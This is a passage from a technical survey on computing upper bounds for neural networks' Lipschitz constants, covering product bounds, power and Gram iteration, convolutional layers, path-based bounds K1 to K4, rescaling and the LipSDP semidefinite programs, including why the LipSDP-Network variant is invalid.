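The product is too large because the layers don't all reach their worst cases at the same time. Under L∞, changing each input by at most 1 can change the first hidden unit's input by 3, and the second layer would double that if both units changed by 3. But the second unit's input, x₁ − x₂, can change by at most 2. Raising x₁ and x₂ by 1 each changes the first unit's input by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged.

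### Sums, skip connections and pooling

If a network adds the outputs of two parts f and g, the constant of the sum is at most L_f + L_g, by the triangle inequality. A residual block computes x + φ(x), where φ is a short chain of layers, so its constant is at most 1 + L_φ. This bound can be much larger than the true constant. For φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. For a stack of 20 residual blocks in which every φ has constant 1, the bound is 2²⁰, about a million.

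Luo and colleagues give a formula for any network without loops, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds the products over all paths. The 20 residual blocks have 2²⁰ paths, because a path can go either through φ or around it in each block. The survey describes a blockwise product as tighter than this sum, but the two are equal if each block's bound comes from the same path formula, because multiplying out the product gives exactly one term per path.

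Scaman and Virmaux turned such rules into AutoLip, an algorithm that works on a computation graph. This is the list of simple operations that a deep-learning library keeps in order to compute derivatives. AutoLip starts with a bound of 1 for the input and goes through the list once. At each operation, it multiplies the bound of every incoming value by the largest possible size of the partial derivative with respect to that value, and adds up the products. For their example ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − w·sin x|, with w positive, the steps are:

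1. x/2 gets 1/2, and w·sin x gets w.
2. The difference x/2 − w·sin x gets 1/2 + w, and taking the absolute value leaves this unchanged.
3. The logarithmic term is a softplus of x/2, whose slope is at most 1, so it gets 1/2.
4. The sum gets 1 + w.

In this case 1 + w is also the exact constant. But AutoLip would give 2 for x − x, whose exact constant is 0, because it adds the sizes of the derivatives and ignores their signs. It also gives no finite bound when some partial derivative is unbounded, as happens when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

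Max-pooling replaces each small window of an image with the window's largest value. Its L∞ constant is 1, since changing every pixel by at most 0.1 changes the largest by at most 0.1. In the other norms, the constant is 1 only if the windows don't overlap, though Gouk and colleagues, and Scaman and Virmaux, use 1 for those norms too. A common design uses windows of 3 by 3 pixels that move two pixels at a time, so one pixel can lie in four windows. If that pixel is the largest in all four, raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1. The L2 constant is therefore 2, and the L1 constant is 4. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the overlap by using the number of windows, 4, which is a valid L2 bound but twice as large as necessary.

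Batch normalization is another factor that is easy to miss. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and its constant is the largest of these numbers in absolute value. Delattre and colleagues note that calculations for whole networks rarely include it. If its constant is above 1, leaving out batch normalization can make the product smaller than the network's true constant.

### Power iteration

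Unlike the L1 and L∞ norms, which need only sums, the spectral norm takes an iterative calculation. The usual one is the power method, also called power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W and then by Wᵀ.
3. Divide the result by its length to get the new v, and go back to step 2.
4. After the last round, report the length of Wv.

The singular vectors of W are perpendicular directions, and W stretches each one by a factor called its singular value. Every round multiplies the part of v along each direction by the square of that direction's singular value. So v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest singular value, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. This can take thousands of rounds if the two largest singular values are close together.

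For the first matrix of the small network, starting from v = (1, 0), the length of Wv is 1.414 at first and then 1.844, 2.221, 2.294 and 2.302, approaching the spectral norm of 2.303. These estimates can't exceed the spectral norm, because each is how far W stretches one vector of length 1, and the norm is the most W stretches any such vector. Stopping early can therefore make the product of the layers' constants too small to be a valid upper bound. The first value, 1.414, times the second layer's 1.414 gives 2, which is below the network's true L2 constant of 2.236.

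### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues bound the spectral norm from above using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. This bound is usually loose, but Gram iteration tightens it by repeatedly replacing the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After a few rounds, the largest singular value is much larger than the others, and the Frobenius norm barely exceeds it. Taking the square root of that norm once for each round gives an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm.

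For the same matrix, the bound is 2.646 before squaring and 2.360, 2.306 and 2.3028 after one, two and three squarings. Repeated squaring produces very large numbers, so the algorithm divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm in each round and records the factor. It has to put these factors back at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

Delattre and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000:

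| Method | Rounds | Average error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | 3.3% too low | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration | 100 | 0.14% too low | 10 ms |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | 0.0002% too low | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 ms |

Underestimating each layer's constant by 3.3% would shrink the product over 50 layers to less than a fifth of its correct value. The main advantage of power iteration is that it only requires a way to multiply vectors by the matrix, whereas Gram iteration has to store the matrix and multiply it by itself.

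### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it. If the layer's input and output each have 64 channels of 56 by 56 pixels, the matrix has about 40 billion entries, nearly all zero or repeated.

The L1 and L∞ norms can still be computed with sums alone. Gouk and colleagues show that the L∞ norm is the largest total of absolute kernel weights feeding one output channel, and the L1 norm is the largest total leaving one input channel. Their derivation assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. If the layer pads the image with zeros instead, some sums near the edges have fewer terms, so the formulas still give upper bounds.

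Power iteration can compute the spectral norm by applying the layer itself, without building the matrix W. Multiplying by W is an ordinary convolution, and multiplying by Wᵀ is the transposed convolution that libraries already use in backpropagation. Scaman and Virmaux combine both steps by using automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², which equals WᵀWx for any layer f(x) = Wx + b.

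Some earlier work rearranged the kernel into a small matrix and used that matrix's spectral norm in place of the layer's. Gouk and colleagues found that this often differed greatly from the true norm. For example, a single-channel kernel that averages 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights of 1/9, so the small matrix has norm 1/3. But if the image's edges wrap around, the layer leaves an image of uniform brightness unchanged, so its norm is at least 1.

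Multiplying by the square root of the number of kernel positions, here 3, turns the shortcut into a valid upper bound. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes a bound of this kind, which takes the smallest spectral norm among four rearrangements of the kernel, and proposes a more accurate one. These bounds take little compute because the calculation doesn't depend on the image size. They still require the spectral norm of a small matrix, which power iteration can underestimate. For one layer of ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutions, Delattre and colleagues got 2.03 from the four-rearrangement method with 50 rounds of power iteration, when the true norm was about 2.05. The layer's kernel covers a single pixel, so the rearrangement adds no error and the shortfall must come from stopping the iteration early.

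Gram iteration is practical for convolutions whose edges wrap around, because a Fourier transform then splits the layer's huge matrix into one small matrix per frequency. The layer's norm is the largest of these matrices' norms. On ResNet18, the method took one or two milliseconds per layer and matched the exact values for wrapped edges to within 0.01. The four-rearrangement bounds were 2% to 80% too high for most layers, and the resulting bound for the whole network was 88 times larger than the reference calculation's.

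Most networks pad with zeros, and a wrapped calculation alone doesn't guarantee an upper bound for them. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two methods that do. One multiplies the wrapped result by a correction factor, which is close to 1 when the image is much larger than the kernel. The other runs Gram iteration directly on the kernel by convolving it with itself. In the paper's tests on zero-padded layers, power iteration's estimate was still below the true norm after 100 rounds.

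### Why the product is loose

Even with exact layer norms, the product bound gets worse with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, the largest Jacobian norm on a fine grid is a good estimate of the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | Grid estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
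| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The grid estimate rises less than threefold, while the product rises nearly 600-fold. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the product of the layer norms was 36 million. AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, so if that calculation used a constant of 1 for pooling, a bound proven this way would be higher.

One cause is misalignment between layers. The L2 product is exact only if the change that one layer stretches most leaves the activation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the small network, the first matrix stretches most towards roughly (0.96, −0.29), while the second responds most to equal changes in both units.

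Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much multiplying the layers' constants overestimates the network's constant in an idealized case, where each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. The overlap between two directions, written as unit vectors, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. About half of these products are positive, and the overlap is largest when a ReLU layer keeps those and drops the rest. In high dimensions this largest overlap is 1/π, so each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the product is too large by a factor of about 97.

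Their algorithm SeqLip recovers part of this. It splits the weight matrices into factors so that each activation layer sits between two of them, then searches each layer's on/off patterns separately for the worst case. For the ten-layer network, it lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463. For AlexNet it gave 5.45 million, but that figure is an estimate rather than a proven upper bound, because it was computed with a greedy search and only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

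*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several more reasons why the product bound can be loose. The most extreme is a dead unit, one that is off for every input. For example, if y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound is 10⁶. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0. The layer norms don't reflect which values y can take. They also leave out the biases, a weakness shared by the semidefinite programming bounds.

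Large stretches can also cancel between layers. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer divides the first by 100, again leaving the second unchanged. Without an activation in between, the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100 × 1 = 100. Weight matrices like these are ill-conditioned, meaning they stretch some directions far more than others.

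### Rescaling the units

With ReLU, part of the looseness comes only from how the weights are scaled. A positive factor c can move through a ReLU, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the product bound but not the network's function. Applying c = 1000 to the first unit of the small network raises the L2 product from 3.26 to about 2,236. Kuang and colleagues point out that every ReLU network has an equivalent version whose product bound is as large as we like.

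Rescaling can also lower the bound. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weights by √2 and divide its outgoing weight by √2, the two spectral norms become √6 and √1.5, and their product is exactly 3. No other rescaling of this network gives a lower bound, so the remaining gap between 3 and 2.236 has other causes.

Kuang and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 97% test accuracy. They used an optimizer to search for the 200 scaling factors that minimize the product of the spectral norms, then compared the result with that of ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming.

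| Method | L2 upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. Any positive scaling factors give a valid bound, so the bound holds even if the optimizer stops before it finds the best ones. The experiment covers one small network whose true constant is unknown, so we can't tell from it how loose the bound of 17.88 still is. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between the two methods nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but they give no figures for this.

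### The product bound as a training target

Many researchers consider the product bound too loose to be useful for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that it is typically "overly pessimistic" for networks trained by gradient descent. The measurements above support this view, at least for deep networks.

Kuang and colleagues reply that this describes networks whose training ignored the bound. A large network can usually represent nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, and ordinary training doesn't select for a set with a small product. Adding a penalty on the product to the training objective can lower the bound while hardly changing the function, which brings the bound closer to the true constant.

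They prove a version of this for networks without activations whose layers together leave every input unchanged. The true constant is then 1. The product bound equals 1 exactly when every weight matrix stretches all directions equally, and these weights also minimize the product. So in this case, minimizing the bound makes it exact. There is no such theorem for networks with activations, and the evidence is experimental. On MNIST, networks trained with the penalty were competitive with designs based on tighter bounds.

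## Sharper formulas for the L1 and L∞ norms

The product bound uses only the fact that the activation functions' slopes never exceed 1 in absolute value. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the bound's looseness to this. The slopes of ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never fall below 0, and formulas that use this fact give smaller bounds directly from the weights.

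Take a network with ℓ hidden layers and weight matrices W₀, W₁, …, W_ℓ. For two hidden layers, its Jacobian is

W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀

where the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ contain the activation slopes at the input x. Pintore and Després ignore the link between x and the slopes. They let every diagonal entry take any value between 0 and 1, and call the largest resulting norm K. Every real Jacobian is among the candidates, so K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It can be too large, because it includes activation patterns that no input produces. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), K is 2 and the true constant is 1. In the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) every pattern occurs, so K is exact.

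The norm is convex in each diagonal matrix, so it reaches its maximum when all the entries are 0 or 1. That still leaves 2ⁿ combinations for n hidden units. Pintore and Després compare four upper bounds on K, labelled K1 to K4, that take less computation.

### K1: merging layers

Any diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1 equals ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z is a diagonal matrix with entries between −1 and 1. Substituting this into the Jacobian and multiplying out gives

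W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ = ¼ (W₂W₁W₀ + W₂Z₂W₁W₀ + W₂W₁Z₁W₀ + W₂Z₂W₁Z₁W₀)

Multiplying by Z never lengthens a vector, so the norm of Z is at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the Jacobian is at most

K1 = ¼ (‖W₂W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂W₁‖ ‖W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₀‖)

Each activation layer either merges the matrices on its two sides or separates them, so ℓ hidden layers give 2^ℓ terms. Only the fully separated term equals the product bound. The others can be much smaller, because large stretches may cancel when the matrices multiply. But K1 always includes the fully separated term, so it can't be less than the product bound divided by 2^ℓ.

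Combettes and Pesquet proved this bound for the L2 norm in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019), and Pintore and Després showed that it holds for every Lp norm. The original version also covers activations with slopes between 1 − 2α and 1, for any α from 0 to 1. Merging then has weight 1 − α and separating has weight α. ReLU has α = ½. The absolute value function has slopes −1 and 1, so α = 1. In that case only the fully separated term remains, and K1 equals the product bound. Swish divided by 1.1 has α ≈ 0.546.

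### K2: splitting between neighbouring layers

K2 is the SeqLip bound of Scaman and Virmaux. It starts from the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ does all the stretching. SeqLip splits the stretching of each inner matrix equally between the activation layers on its two sides. For two hidden layers,

K2 = (max over D₂ of ‖W₂ D₂ U₁ √Σ₁‖) × (max over D₁ of ‖√Σ₁ V₁ᵀ D₁ W₀‖)

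With two layers of 20 units, this leaves about 2 million patterns to check instead of a trillion. With one hidden layer there is nothing to split, so K2 equals K, which is exact for the small network.

For layers of more than about 20 units, Scaman and Virmaux replace the full search with gradient ascent. The result was within 1% of the true maximum wherever they could check it, but it is still an estimate.

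The ideal reduction, by a factor of π per activation layer, requires the second singular value to be negligible. If it is a tenth of the largest, the theorem guarantees a reduction by a factor of only about 1.9, and if it is half the largest, the theorem guarantees no reduction. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the greedy version of SeqLip lowered the product bound by a factor of 2 with four layers and by a factor of 5.4 with ten layers, where the bound fell from 4.5 million to 820,000.

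K2 never exceeds the product bound in L2, because rotations preserve Euclidean length. Rotations can change a vector's L∞ norm, so this guarantee does not hold in L∞.

### K3: adding up paths

Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to one output, and it contributes the product of the weights and slopes along the way. Replacing every slope by 1 and every weight by its absolute value can only increase the size of the sum. If abs(W) is the matrix of absolute values of W, then every Jacobian entry is at most as large as the matching entry of abs(W₂) abs(W₁) abs(W₀). The norm of this product is K3:

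K3 = ‖abs(W₂) abs(W₁) abs(W₀)‖

For L∞, K3 is the largest total over all paths that end at one output. For L1, it is the largest total over all paths that start at one input.

The small network has four paths. The two from x₁ have weights 1 and 1, and the two from x₂ have weights 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 5, which is K3 for L∞. For L1, the absolute values add up to 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, and K3 is the larger sum, 3. The true L1 constant is 2, because the two paths from x₂ have opposite signs and partly cancel when both units are on.

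K3 is never larger than the product bound in L1 or L∞. This is because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and abs(W) has the same L1 and L∞ norms as W, since these norms depend only on the absolute values of the entries. Taking absolute values can increase the spectral norm, however. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, but replacing −1 by 1 raises it to 2. K3 is therefore a valid upper bound in L2, but it can be larger than the product bound. For the small network, K3 is √13 ≈ 3.61 and the product bound is 3.26.

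Pintore and Després present K3 as new, although Combettes and Pesquet had already stated it for a family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L∞.

Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change K3, because the factor on the incoming weights cancels the one on the outgoing weights along every path. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that the right rescaling makes the L∞ product bound equal to K3. In the small network, we can divide each unit's incoming weights by their absolute sum, which is 3 for one unit and 2 for the other, and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number. The first matrix then has L∞ norm 1 and the second, (3, 2), has norm 5, so the product falls from 6 to 5. K3 is therefore the smallest L∞ product bound that rescaling can give, and we can compute it without searching for the right rescaling.

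K3 is exact for a ReLU network whose weights are all nonnegative, because taking absolute values leaves the weights unchanged and a large enough positive input turns on every unit reachable from the input.

### K4: combining the two

Pintore and Després obtain K4 by expanding the Jacobian as for K1 and then bounding each term with absolute values as for K3:

K4 = ¼ (‖abs(W₂W₁W₀)‖ + ‖abs(W₂) abs(W₁W₀)‖ + ‖abs(W₂W₁) abs(W₀)‖ + ‖abs(W₂) abs(W₁) abs(W₀)‖)

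In the L1 and L∞ norms, these bounds satisfy

K ≤ K4 ≤ min(K1, K3) ≤ product bound

The proof takes four short steps:

1. K ≤ K4, because the entries of Z are at most 1 in absolute value. Each term of the expansion is therefore no larger, entry by entry, than the matching product of absolute-value matrices.
2. K4 ≤ K1, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and taking absolute values leaves those norms unchanged.
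3. K4 ≤ K3, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Every entry of abs(W₂W₁) is therefore at most the matching entry of abs(W₂) abs(W₁), so none of the 2^ℓ terms exceeds K3, and neither does their average.
4. K1 is at most the product bound because none of its terms exceeds it, and K3 is at most the product bound as shown above.

For the small network, the merged matrix W₁W₀ is (2, 1), and abs(W₁) abs(W₀) is (2, 3). In L∞ their norms are 3 and 5, and the product bound is 6. This gives K1 = (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, K3 = 5 and K4 = (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

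| Norm | Product bound | K1 | K3 | K4 | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| L2 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 3.61 | 2.92 | 2.24 |
| L∞ | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In L2, K4 is still a valid bound but is larger than K1, because step 2 fails.

### What the bounds cost

K3 requires the least computation. For L∞, it is the network's largest output when every weight is replaced by its absolute value, the biases and ReLUs are removed, and the input is a vector of ones. For L1, the same calculation runs backwards from the outputs, with transposed matrices. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) added up all the paths of ResNet18 in 15 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU (*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*).

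The 2023 paper by Gonon and colleagues gives the sum as 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a trained ResNet18, counting all 1,000 outputs and the paths that start at biases. This is about 10²⁷ per output, far too large for any useful guarantee. For deeper ResNets, the sum overflowed single-precision arithmetic. Pruning reduces the sum, because setting one weight to zero removes every path through it. After 19 rounds of pruning the sum was about 10¹⁷, and for the first 11 rounds the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original.

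K1 and K4 have 2^ℓ terms, which is over a million for 20 hidden layers. For K1, Combettes and Pesquet avoid computing every term separately by grouping the terms according to the last activation layer that separates two matrices. Each group uses the K1 of the part of the network before that layer, which earlier steps have already computed. The calculation needs only the norm of the product of each run of consecutive matrices, and a network with 20 hidden layers has 231 such runs.

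A similar grouping works for K4 if we sum the absolute-value matrices before taking the norm. The result is a valid bound and, by the triangle inequality, never exceeds K4. With a single output and the L∞ norm, it equals K4. Even with grouping, computing K1 and K4 requires the individual entries of merged matrices such as W₂W₁, which can be very large for convolutional layers, while computing K3 only requires passing one vector through the network.

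### Random networks and the x² network

Pintore and Després computed all the bounds for 1,000 networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, 3 outputs, and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each network has only 16 hidden units, so they could find K by checking all 65,536 patterns. The table gives each L∞ bound divided by the product bound.

| | K | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
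| Average | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Smallest | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Largest | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

K4 has the lowest average of the four, but it is still about twice K's. Combettes and Pesquet had run the same test in L2, where K1 averaged 0.67 of the product bound and K averaged 0.45. For these networks, the product bound is much looser in L∞ than in L2, so a better formula can improve on it more.

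A second test used networks that approximate x² for x between 0 and 1, whose true constant has a simple formula. They are built from the hat function g, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g repeatedly, r times in total, gives a zigzag g_r with slopes ±2^r, and

x² = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − …

A ReLU network with ℓ hidden layers can compute x and the first ℓ corrections exactly. Its steepest slope is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 2^(−ℓ), which equals 2 − 2^(−ℓ).

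| Hidden layers | True constant | Product bound | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 3.53 | 3.65 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 33 | 6.92 | 6.46 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 1.984 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 49.2 | 7 | 1.984 |

K4 is exact at every depth tested. The case of one hidden layer shows how this can happen. The network computes g(x) as 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), and its three paths have weights ½, −½ and 1, where the last path carries x itself. Exactly one of the two units in the formula for g is on at any x other than ½, so the steepest slope is 1 + ½ = 1.5. K3 counts the paths through both units and gives 2. The two paths cancel in the merged matrix, which leaves 1. K4 is the average of 2 and 1, so it counts one of the two paths and gives the exact value, 1.5.

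This depends on how the weights represent the function. On the same interval, g(x) also equals ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2). The three paths then have weights −½, 1 and 1, and K4 is (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2, although the true constant is still 1.5. K is also 2, because it includes an impossible pattern where 4x − 2 is positive and 2x is not. With this representation, K4 grows linearly with depth and the other bounds grow exponentially.

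Pintore and Després built similar networks for the product xy, with inputs between −1 and 1. All the bounds they computed, including K4, grew exponentially with depth, although xy itself has an L∞ constant of only 2 on this square. So the exact result for x² seems to be a special case.

### Max-pooling and convolutional networks

A max-pooling layer mixes several entries, so a diagonal matrix of slopes can't describe it. Pintore and Després extend the bounds in two ways. Their "explicit" method takes maxima of two numbers at a time, using

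max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|

The absolute value is ±(a − b), so the formula has the same form as ½(I + Z) and fits into the expansions for K1 and K4. A 2 × 2 pixel window takes two steps, one along the rows and one along the columns. Larger windows take more steps, and each extra step doubles the number of terms.

The "implicit" method handles the whole window at once. The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the largest entry and 0 for the others. This is the average of a row of ones and a row with 1 for the largest entry and −1 for the others. Taking absolute values turns the second row into ones too, so the bound doesn't depend on which entry is largest.

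Both methods bound the maximum as if it were the sum of the entries in the window. In L1 this doesn't loosen the bound if the windows don't overlap. In L∞ it multiplies the bound by 4 for a window of 2 by 2 pixels, although the true constant of max-pooling is 1. For K3 in L∞, this can be fixed simply by keeping the maximum in the forward pass instead of replacing it with a sum. This works because each number in that pass is an upper bound on one unit's L∞ constant, and the constant of a maximum of several functions is at most the largest of their constants.

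Pintore and Després tested three small convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits with 97% to 98% accuracy. Each has two convolutional layers, two pooling layers and two fully connected layers. Model A uses average-pooling first and max-pooling second, B uses max-pooling twice, and C is B with twice as many filters and hidden units. These are the bounds from the implicit method:

| Model | Norm | Product bound | K1 | K3 | K4 |
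|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L1 | 2,172 | 406 | 802 | 235 |
| B | L1 | 8,916 | 1,759 | 3,190 | 995 |
| C | L1 | 13,480 | 2,488 | 3,790 | 1,216 |
| A | L∞ | 76,020 | 12,680 | 33,640 | 8,197 |
| B | L∞ | 392,500 | 64,210 | 128,600 | 33,280 |
| C | L∞ | 638,800 | 100,700 | 160,200 | 38,320 |

In L1, K4 is 9 to 11 times smaller than the product bound. The table overstates the similar improvement in L∞ because its product bounds include the unnecessary factor for max-pooling. If the windows are 2 by 2, as is usual, using the true constant of 1 lowers the product bound to about 19,000 for A, 24,500 for B and 39,900 for C. The corrected bound is lower than K4 for B and only slightly higher for C.

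The explicit method gave far larger bounds, and Pintore and Després conclude that the implicit method is sharper. This comparison is doubtful. For 2 by 2 windows, both methods should give the same L∞ product bound, because two steps of norm 2 also multiply to 4. But the reported explicit bound is 2,500 times the implicit one for B and 40,000 times for C. These ratios are the squared products of the filter counts, (5 × 10)² for B and (10 × 20)² for C. The code for the explicit method probably added values across channels, which max-pooling never does.

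Training with a strong penalty on the squared weights lowered K4 for model B in L1 from 995 to 102, while accuracy fell to between 95% and 97%. The true Lipschitz constants of these networks are unknown, so the smaller bound doesn't show that the constant itself fell.

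## Semidefinite programming bounds for the L2 norm

The formulas K1 to K4 expand the Jacobian into many terms and add up their norms. Another approach is to write the slope restriction as quadratic inequalities and search for the combination of them that proves the smallest bound. This search is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem in which a matrix is constrained to have no negative eigenvalues. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as LipSDP, and nearly all later SDP bounds for the L2 constant build on it.

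### One hidden layer

Take two inputs to a network with one hidden layer. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, Δz the difference between what enters the hidden units, and Δh the difference between what leaves them. The biases cancel, so Δz = W₀Δx, and the outputs differ by W₁Δh. If the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, each entry of Δh lies between 0 and the matching entry of Δz. A single inequality expresses this for unit i:

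Δhᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0

We can multiply each unit's inequality by a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. If T is the diagonal matrix of these weights, then twice the sum is

2 Δhᵀ T (W₀Δx − Δh) ≥ 0

The goal is to prove that ‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then an upper bound on the L2 constant. Suppose we find ρ and T such that

‖W₁Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Δhᵀ T (W₀Δx − Δh) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δh, including pairs that the network never produces. For a pair that it does produce, the last term is at least 0, so the first two terms must add up to at most 0. That is the inequality we wanted.

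The left side is a quadratic expression in the entries of Δx and Δh, so the condition is about one symmetric matrix. With a semicolon between its two rows of blocks, the matrix

[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ]

must have no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is an SDP, and a solver can find the global minimum.

For a fixed T, the best ρ has a formula. If 2T − W₁ᵀW₁ has only positive eigenvalues, the smallest valid ρ is the largest eigenvalue of

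W₀ᵀT (2T − W₁ᵀW₁)⁻¹ TW₀

For the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both diagonal entries of T set to 1.7, the formula gives a matrix with rows (4.13, 2.06) and (2.06, 4.86). Its largest eigenvalue is 6.59, so the bound is √6.59 ≈ 2.57, between the true constant 2.24 and the product bound 3.26. With entries of 1.125 for the first unit and 4.5 for the second, the matrix is exactly 5.0625 times the identity, and the bound falls to 2.25, the smallest that any diagonal T gives.

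T serves as a certificate for the bound, so users can check the result without trusting the solver. Computing the eigenvalues of the matrix for the returned ρ and T should reveal failures such as the invalid bound for the bicycle-rental network.

The same argument works for activations whose slopes lie between any two numbers α and β, using (Δhᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues assume that α is at least 0 and write that every activation used in deep learning satisfies this. GELU and Swish have negative slopes at some inputs, but the proof also works for negative α.

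### One weight per unit or one per layer

LipSDP-Neuron gives every hidden unit its own weight, while LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for each layer, which leaves fewer numbers to optimize. For the small network, the bounds compare as follows:

| Method | L2 upper bound |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 3.26 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | 3.00 |
| K1 | 2.75 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.57 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2.25 |
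| Exact constant | 2.24 |

Neither variant can give a looser bound than the product bound, because both optimize over T and some allowed T already proves the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* gives such a T for any depth, with one weight per layer. With one hidden layer, this T is ‖W₁‖² times the identity.

If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound, because dividing that unit's tᵢ by 1,000² restores the original inequality. LipSDP-Layer doesn't allow this adjustment for a single unit, so its bound depends on how the weights are scaled.

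### The variant that turned out to be invalid

The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for every pair of units in the network:

(Δh₁ − Δh₂) ((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0

This inequality is false, although it looks like the slope restriction applied to the difference between two units. If one ReLU unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0, then Δz₁ = Δz₂ = 1, Δh₁ = 1 and Δh₂ = 0, so the left side is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1.

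The error can make the bound far too small. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we use the false inequality with weight ½, the matrix condition holds for every positive ρ, so the method would return a bound of 0.

The proof mistakenly uses the same function from Δz to Δh for all units. Each unit's function has slopes between 0 and 1, but it depends on the input at which the unit starts. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE* (2024), credit Patricia Pauli and co-authors with a 2021 counterexample and conclude that only the Neuron and Layer variants are valid. The 2019 paper's results for LipSDP-Network, which it had presented as the most accurate of the three variants, therefore no longer count as upper bounds.

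### Many layers

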